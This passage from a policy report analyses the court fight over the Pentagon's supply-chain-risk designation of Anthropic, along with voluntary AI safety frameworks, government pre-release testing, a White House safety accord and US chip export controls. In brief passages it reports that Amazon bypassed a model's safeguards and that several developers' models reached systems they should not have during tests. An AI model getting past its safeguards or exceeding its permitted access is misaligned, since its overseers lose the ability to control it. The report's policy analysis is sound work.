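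Much of Lin's evidence came from the government's own conduct, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model it was deploying for cyber defence.

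The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read FASCSA as also requiring malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

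*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited as evidence the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, Claude's refusals of tasks for government users, and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

The record appears to contain little evidence of refusals. Lin described one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version once the Pentagon had deployed it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. A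 court that defers to the Pentagon on security could reasonably accept this, but most suppliers of complex software could also supply altered updates.

The two rulings are compatible as interpretations of two different laws. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because Section 3252 requires the supplier to have a bad motive and FASCSA, in the majority's reading, does not. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures, whereas the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Hegseth made both designations on the same day and on the same facts. The findings may differ partly because Lin was also judging Hegseth's and Trump's posts, which directly attacked Anthropic's ideology.

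Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

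### Declining to buy and punishing

Suppose a company writes navigation software for military drones and also runs a hotel-booking site. Three things that the Pentagon might want to do have different legal standing:

- It may buy its AI, or its navigation software, from somebody else. Both courts left it this freedom.
- It may forbid the company to use Claude in its work on the drones. The FASCSA designation allows this for as long as it stands.
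- It may not make the company stop using Claude for the hotel site. Hegseth's order of 27 February did exactly that, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorised it.

According to Mondaq, contractors must remove Claude from Pentagon work only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* still advises them to treat the designation as an active requirement.

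The reason for a decision matters as well as its reach. Lin ruled that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they dropped Claude on Trump's instructions. Agencies may normally change software suppliers whenever they like, but these had carried out an order that she found to be a punishment for speech. An agency that switched because another model was cheaper or more useful would face little legal risk. This rule is hard to enforce, because a gatekeeper that wants to punish a supplier can usually find an ordinary commercial reason, and few will state their motives publicly.

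### Did the looser limit spread?

Anthropic's concessions are the clearest sign that the condition changed a developer's terms. After the Pentagon's demand, the company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions on military use, which it probably would not have done otherwise. The case is therefore partial conditional adoption, even though it ended in a refusal.

The evidence on other developers is weaker. Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If he was right, the new term made little difference to those vendors' policies, and the Pentagon was selecting suppliers that already had no objection. A law firm wrote on Mondaq that rivals moved quickly to offer their models for defence and classified work after the break with Anthropic. This shows that they wanted the business, but it doesn't show what they conceded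 to get it.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break. In a memorandum to his staff, later published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, but his complaint suggests that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's business with some safeguard attached. If that safeguard lets OpenAI refuse a lawful use, the Pentagon gave a rival something close to what it had denied Anthropic, but if it only restates existing law, OpenAI accepted the looser limit in full. Lin's order doesn't reproduce the contract, so it doesn't show which is true, and it doesn't give terms for Google or xAI either. Hegseth's memorandum would require the "any lawful use" term in any new AI contract with those companies, but the signed contracts may not all contain it in the same words.

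Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and four technology trade associations filed another, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither brief shows what the companies agreed to. If these employees have any influence, a developer may accept the Pentagon's term while much of its staff would prefer a stricter one.

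GSA's March draft also included "any lawful use" in its licence terms. GSA, which had many sellers to satisfy, dropped the term by June, while the Pentagon kept it in its dispute with a single seller, Anthropic.

The "any lawful use" term may spread more through fear than through negotiation. Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members worried about similar treatment without prior findings or process. A developer that hopes for defence work now has a reason never to write such prohibitions into its terms, and outsiders would not see that decision.

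The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply beyond contract terms. A developer could accept "any lawful use" in writing and still train its model to refuse some requests, as the leading developers do. The majority counted restrictions built into Claude as part of the risk. The Pentagon could therefore try to use the same power against a developer whose contract contains no prohibitions, and the developer's easiest protection would be to train a version that refuses less. This would probably not affect ordinary customers much. Anthropic already had separate models and a separate usage policy for national security work, so a developer can confine looser limits to that work.

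### What the refusal cost

Anthropic had a good outside option in its many other customers, and the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Hegseth withheld the contract and also tried to make that outside option worse by ordering military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. In the enlargement cases described earlier, the European Union typically only withheld the reward.

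Anthropic told the court that if all the measures took effect, it expected to lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. These are a plaintiff's forecasts, though the government did not rebut them. The documented losses are smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of working with it. In April the D.C. Circuit described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to a single company.

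Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled them after the March designation, but the government argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all its dealings with the company.

The government also pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already suspended most of the measures, so the growth does not show that Anthropic could have comfortably survived the full blacklist. Anthropic does seem able to bear the narrower exclusion from defence work. On 19 November, while the FASCSA designation was in force, it listed its shares on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon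 și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic still estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business through the exclusion, but no court has assessed that figure.

The government's own need for Claude weakened its position, because a threat to shut a developer out of government is less believable when other parts of the government keep buying from it. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. In October, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic while the Pentagon was still excluding the company.

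Anthropic's position was that giving up the limits it considered essential would erode its founding purpose. Other revenue made it possible to refuse on those grounds, but a richer company without that conviction might well have signed. A start-up that earned most of its money from defence contracts could have shared the conviction and had no realistic way to act on it, let alone pay for two lawsuits.

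## Pre-release testing agreements and the White House accord

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have adopted several safety practices that no contract or law required when they began. Many publish a framework for handling dangerous capabilities, five let the US government test models before release, and in September 2026 executives of six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Unlike most of the contract terms described so far, these standards aim directly at severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. If standards can spread this widely when no gatekeeper formally withholds anything, wide adoption under an access condition is weaker evidence that the condition caused it.

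### Safety frameworks, from Anthropic to Seoul

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first frameworks between September 2023 and 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds. Thirteen of the signatories had not published a framework at the time. They included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so no single government could easily have put pressure on all of them.

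Four more companies joined later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 companies in March 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had published theirs in the month of the Paris summit, almost a year and a half after Anthropic's first policy. The deadline probably explains that timing. Eight companies missed it and suffered no obvious penalty.

METR's comparison found a common core. The frameworks name dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and commit the developer to test for them. As a model approaches a threshold, the developer must protect its weights better and restrict its use, and if the safeguards fall short it should pause. The frameworks differ in the dangers they cover and in how firm their promises are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also track whether a model could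 automate AI research, whereas Meta's first framework dealt only with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's version of February 2025 similarly warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Without a gatekeeper, competition can wear a standard down as well as spread it. (California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, which a later section covers, now give such frameworks some legal backing.)

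### Testing by CAISI

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examine major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 but kept the testing, and CAISI renegotiated both agreements to fit the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

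On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, developers often give CAISI a version of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets evaluators measure what the model can do instead of how often it refuses. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies would not need to give this much access for good publicity alone.

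The timing also suggests some pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that reports of a possible mandatory review had appeared the day before. The companies can't have negotiated their agreements in a day, but Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI during the spring on an executive order whose early draft would have made review mandatory. Google, at least, may have signed with that prospect in mind.

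### Thirty days of early access

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, setting up a second channel for testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. This section of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks.

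Trump had cancelled an earlier signing, planned for 21 May, because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). That draft would have given the government 90 days. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who influenced GSA's clause, writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Lawfare, 2026) that the more revealing objection was a legal one, that a voluntary review could become a licence in all but name. She sees the clause against licensing as "the residue of a fight" over that question.

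*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials completed the framework by its August deadline but had not published it by 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose whether a review took place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that there are no public criteria for trusted partners.

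Most public information about participation comes from the participants. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, and Google announced on 30 September that it was giving the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, as Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports. A developer that declined would have little reason to announce it, so the scheme may look more widely accepted than it is.

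### The export controls of June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing that the government could stop a release without a licensing scheme for models. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models, and Anthropic switched both off for its customers. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

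The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. This looks like conditional adoption, since Anthropic regained access to its market and accepted duties covering future models, though the letter doesn't show which of these duties it would have offered anyway. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

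The order's clause against licensing did not prevent any of this, because it restricts only what officials may do under one section of the order. Officials and developers all knew what had just happened to Anthropic when they discussed voluntary release standards. Those talks were under way by July and covered who should get access to new models in the US and abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*.

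### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". (Trump ordered agencies that day to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI, so the title does not refer to machines more capable than people.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company should have four layers of control:

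- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

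Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to National Law Review it has no penalties, supervising agency, qualifications for auditors or requirement to publish their reports. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor and keep the results private. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

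AI Central, a newsletter, argues that the signatories promised only what they already did, because every frontier developer already has safety teams, external evaluations and some board oversight. If so, the accord only identified willing companies. The argument is probably right about the accord's first two layers. It is less convincing about the third, because a company that hires outsiders to test a model for dangerous capabilities has not necessarily let them audit its own monitoring. Existing controls also do not always work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems they should not have. These three companies, half the signatories, had therefore recently failed to prevent something they were now promising to prevent.

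A public promise can have legal force even when no statute requires it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies that break their promises under the accord. The FTC polices deceptive business practices and has long treated a company's breach of its own privacy policy as deceptive. It would need to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead customers and that mattered to their decisions. It should be fairly easy to prove that a company lacks an external auditor or an independent committee, but much harder to prove that its controls are not "robust", because the accord neither defines the word nor sets a deadline.

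The FTC may not want to use the accord this way. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the developers' safety campaign as a strategy for locking out competitors, according to AI Central. The agency disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on 30 September, but it had already been under way for weeks. The Cato Institute worries that the accord places no limits on the government's response, so officials might use export controls when a lawsuit would be enough. Developers that never signed the accord can't be accused of breaking it.

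### When the author of a voluntary scheme is also a customer

Tillipman's main argument about the June order is that federal purchasing can make a voluntary scheme compulsory without changing its text. The major frontier developers already sell to the government and want to sell more. Because the government writes its own purchasing rules, it can turn a preference into a contract term without a new law.

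She describes three ways this could happen. Congress could write the requirement into purchasing law, as it did when it made agencies buy technology that people with disabilities can use. The White House could order it and leave agencies to draft the contract terms, which is how Executive Order 14319 led to GSA's clause. Or a single agency could reward participation when it compares bids, without any general rule.

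Tillipman thinks such a reward may at first change behaviour more than a minimum requirement would. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and gives 10 points to models that have gone through the government's evaluation. Nobody has to take part, but a developer that expects to win or lose by five points has a strong reason to. Once every serious bidder has taken part, the agency can make participation mandatory without losing any of them.

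Agencies also have their own reasons to rely on a central evaluation. Few can judge a frontier model's hacking ability themselves, and no official wants to be the one who chose a model that later causes a major incident. Tillipman cites FedRAMP as a precedent. It began as guidance on cloud security, quickly became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and was later written into law.

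### Do federal buyers favour tested models?

No published contract or solicitation is known to give a developer credit for letting CAISI or the NSA test a model before release. The closest thing is a memorandum that GSA and CAISI signed in March 2026 about USAi, the platform where agencies try out AI models. According to *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026), CAISI will contribute ways to measure how models perform, guidelines for assessing them before an agency deploys them, and other procurement resources. These could help a buyer choose between models, but they don't reward a developer for giving early access. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that GSA did not answer questions about its criteria or whether it would publish the assessments.

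FedScoop's account of GSA's final contract clause mentions no preference for models that CAISI has already evaluated. The June order is slightly more closely linked to purchasing, because it directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". That could bring a covered model new customers. However, as Tillipman points out, the order does not require a developer to request that its model be designated as covered, so gaining customers this way would depend more on the model's capability than on the developer's cooperation.

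The government's purchases are also evidence against a hidden testing requirement. GSA added Gemini to its catalogue in August 2025, nine months before CAISI announced its agreement with Google DeepMind. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers since 2024, and the Pentagon excluded it anyway. If purchasing power explained the accord, the largest federal suppliers should have been keen to sign. But according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting without signing. They may not have been asked to sign, though.

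This evidence doesn't refute Tillipman, who was mostly describing what procurement could do. She also expects much of this to happen through scattered scoring rules that outsiders seldom see. Developers can also fear displeasing a customer without a contract clause being involved. She suggests that other developers drew a lesson from the Pentagon dispute, and OpenAI promised to comply with the June order within days. This pressure may be real, but it is a general incentive to please the government rather than an access condition.

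### Rival explanations

Each explanation for the spread of these standards makes different predictions:

| Explanation | Who joins | When | In what words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Companies that sell, or hope to sell, most to the government | Around large purchases or new buying rules | Claims that a contracting officer can check |
| Imitation | Followers of a respected developer | Soon after the leader, with no outside event | The leader's structure and vocabulary |
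| Reputation | Well-known companies, above all those with a recent embarrassment | After incidents or before public deadlines | Broad, quotable promises |
| Avoiding legislation | Companies that a bill would cover | When a bill or order is close | The bill's main ideas without its penalties |
| Shared concern about risk | Developers of the most capable models, whoever their customers are | After a new dangerous capability appears | Specific measures that cost the developer something |

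Imitation explains the first frameworks fairly well, since they followed one another and share a structure. Their wording differs, though, with Anthropic using "AI Safety Levels" and Google DeepMind using "Critical Capability Levels". Concern for reputation better explains the frameworks that appeared just as the Paris deadline arrived. It also fits the accord, which followed several embarrassing incidents and contains a promise about that kind of failure.

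The prospect of legislation most consistently matches the timing of the agreements and the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI's testing agreements became public in August 2024, the same week California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed binding safety duties had the governor not vetoed it. The May 2026 agreements came while the White House was considering mandatory review. The accord came as states were passing many new laws, and according to Crowell & Moring, many of its principles also appear in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress.

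The signatories' statements complicate this explanation, because they had spent September calling for binding federal oversight, according to AI Central. The newsletter suggests that they want rules modelled on what they already do, which would burden smaller competitors more. The accord mentions possibly turning its steps into law "over time", which is consistent with that strategy but equally consistent with a sincere wish for regulation.

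Developers have also given up sales, which is some evidence that they are really concerned about risk. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to selected partners, and Google withheld Argon from the general public. In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) traces the abandoned May order partly to Mythos. Mythos therefore gave developers reason both to worry about their technology and to expect regulation, so the timing of the 2026 agreements cannot distinguish the two motives. The difference would show if Congress and the White House clearly lost interest in binding rules, because developers concerned mainly about risk would keep giving testers early access, while the others would probably let their agreements lapse.

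Developers seem to have adopted the early frameworks voluntarily, with some imitation. Adoption in 2026 probably owes more to what the government might do to a developer that refused. The best-documented example of such pressure is the export controls on Anthropic, not a purchasing rule. Nvidia may have signed the accord for a similar reason, since it mainly makes chips and most needs Washington's permission to sell them abroad.

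## Conditions on the export of AI chips

Most of the chips that train and run leading AI models fall under US export rules wherever they are made, because their design or manufacture depends on US technology. The US government can therefore set terms for data centres abroad that it could not otherwise regulate. It does so through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, which can require a licence to ship the chips. Almost all of BIS's terms concern where chips end up and who uses them, and none requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

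### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control the supply of AI chips to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Terms for buying advanced chips |
|---|---|
| The US and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Generally no licence, if the buyer certified that it would not pass the chips on or rent them out for training the most advanced models |
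| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia | BIS would normally refuse a licence |
| Everywhere else | BIS would normally grant licences until the country reached a cap |

BIS set the caps in units of total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

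Chips installed by a "validated end user" did not count towards a country's cap. To qualify, a data centre operator had to agree to security measures that BIS could verify, disclose any business with the governments or armed forces of embargoed countries, and pass a review by several US agencies. It could then install up to 633 million TPP in a country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. By then, one validated company could have held more than six times the computing power that the cap allowed for all unvalidated licence holders in the country combined.

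BIS could also raise a country's cap, at most doubling it, if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips. Companies based in the top tier could apply for a single authorisation to build almost anywhere, but could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside that tier and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. US companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

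The rule also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in the top tier could store such weights in most other countries without a licence if the site had specified protections against theft. BIS justified these controls by citing the risk that models could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It has done nothing since that bears as directly on preventing severe accidents, but the controls protected models from theft and did not regulate how developers built or tested them.

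Under the external incentives model described earlier, this offer was well designed because the reward was large and the quantities were published. However, nobody found out whether it worked, because on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements would have applied, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and US allies had protested against it. Any operator that had spent the spring preparing for validated status under the new terms received no reward for doing so.

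### Terms in the Gulf deals

The Trump administration replaced the general offer with negotiated deals. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, partly because US officials feared the chips would reach China. In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to those of the US, protect American technology against diversion, and pay for data centres in the US at least as powerful as those it was getting. US officials said American companies would run much of the campus.

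In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to two AI companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain, which the Saudi state owns. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish these requirements, so outsiders can't tell how they compare with the terms for validated end users. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the processor in this product line at about 54,000 TPP. By that estimate, each company could buy about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country.

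G42, an Emirati AI company, is probably the best example of a chip buyer changing its conduct to satisfy the US government. It had used Huawei equipment and had no obvious commercial reason to give it up. In late 2023 its chief executive said that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the US and China. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under a security agreement backed by the US and UAE governments. This is conditional adoption, but of a standard that covered G42's suppliers, not the safety of models.

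The UAE may since have moved back towards a system of approved buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS's latest rule requires a licence for chips sent to the UAE unless every entity in the transaction is preapproved. BIS's own summary of the rule doesn't mention the UAE.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Before November 2026, BIS's controls applied much more clearly to chips shipped to a Chinese company than to chips in another country on which a Chinese company rented time. Under these controls, according to National Law Review, demand for the most advanced chips fell in China as it rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where operators built data centres and sold the computing power to Chinese customers.

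BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that targets this trade, took effect on 19 November 2026. It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including validated status for data centres and the control on model weights. The new rule covers restricted companies, meaning those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the US if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP.

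A data centre crosses the 12,000,000 threshold with 758 H100s, each rated at 15,832, or with only five of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, which hold 72 processors each. This is a small amount of computing power, because 758 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began. BIS says the aim is to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from training advanced models, but the threshold will also apply to many customers with ordinary business uses. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule let exporters send a buyer more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

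Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between connected sites. The rule counts the combined computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, it gets about 12.7 million TPP, so the rule applies. If the sites are unconnected, each provides only 6.3 million. On a plain reading, the company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without triggering the rule, though it could not easily train one large model across them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that the rule doesn't clearly settle whether an operator must add together the computing power it provides to separate restricted customers.

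The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as long as they generate nothing new and someone reports the arrangement to BIS. It also doesn't cover chips inside the US. A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia could therefore try to rent them from an American data centre. Any customer checks there would have to come from a different rule, which the next section covers.

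### One order, from chip maker to tenant

Suppose a chip maker agrees to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Spain. The data centre plans to rent 800 of them to a software company in Dublin, which trains models for other businesses. Those 800 chips have enough computing power to cross the threshold if the software company uses them to train a model for a restricted company.

| Who | Asks or tells whom | What about |
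|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Data centre | How it checks its tenants, and whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them |
| Data centre | Dublin company | Who owns it, and whether it trains or supplies models for restricted companies |
| Dublin company | Its own clients | Where they and their ultimate parents have their headquarters |
| Chip maker | Data centre | Written notice that a later change of use may need a licence |
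| Data centre | BIS | A licence, before it starts to serve a restricted company above the threshold |

The chip maker must question the customer before shipping anything, and it must be able to show the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the answers. Its questions about ownership must cover more than the company named in the contract, because BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

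The data centre then needs answers from the Dublin company. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the rule covers a tenant from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or supplies it with models. If the Dublin company is using all 800 chips to train a model for a retailer in Shanghai, the chip maker needs a licence, although no Chinese company appears in either contract. The data centre will have to write a duty to question clients into the lease as a flow-down term, because the rule doesn't directly impose that duty on the Dublin company.

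If the Dublin company won't name its clients, the data centre may be unable to tell the chip maker enough to verify compliance. BIS treats this as a "red flag" that the chip maker must resolve before proceeding. If it doesn't, it is presumed to know of a prohibited use and needs a licence. The chip maker therefore has a reason to ask questions that, under an ordinary knowledge test, it would benefit from not asking.

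If the answers are satisfactory, the chip maker can ship without a licence, but it must give the data centre the written notice and keep a record of it. The data centre's duties continue as long as it has the chips. If it replaces the Dublin company with a Chinese tenant two years later, BIS will treat the change as a new transfer that requires a licence, even though the chips have not moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this can apply to chips already installed in a data centre.

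Data centres that already serve restricted companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then isn't enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. BIS did not define the "significant volume" of computing power that triggers this deadline, although the 12 million threshold is the obvious candidate. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the rule's preamble requires a licence after 90 days even for recommender systems, which the rule itself exempts.

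This arrangement spreads customer checks, probably well beyond the data centres that have Chinese tenants. An operator can't know that it has no restricted customers until it has asked all of them, so even a German data centre that serves only local hospitals needs a checking procedure before it can easily buy chips. Katten also advises lenders to add export control checks to their loan terms, and data centres to reserve the right to audit tenants, suspend them and end their contracts. If they follow this advice, they will become a second set of private enforcers.

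The party making the demand also has more bargaining power than under GSA's contract clause, where a small reseller may have to press a huge model developer to accept terms. Here the demand starts with the seller of scarce chips and passes down to customers who need them. But the seller also wants the sale, so it may accept thin answers from a good customer. A tenant can also lie about its clients. How much of the checking becomes a formality will depend on how often BIS examines the answers. At the start of December 2026, the rule was less than two weeks old and there was no public evidence of how data centres had responded.

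### Licences for five more countries

The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high there. Companies headquartered in the US and subsidiaries of US parents are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for BIS to decide on a licence. This may please US industry, but it gives local companies a reason to look for other suppliers.

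This part of the rule puts pressure on governments. BIS will judge applications partly by how effective a country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with US enforcement. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system.

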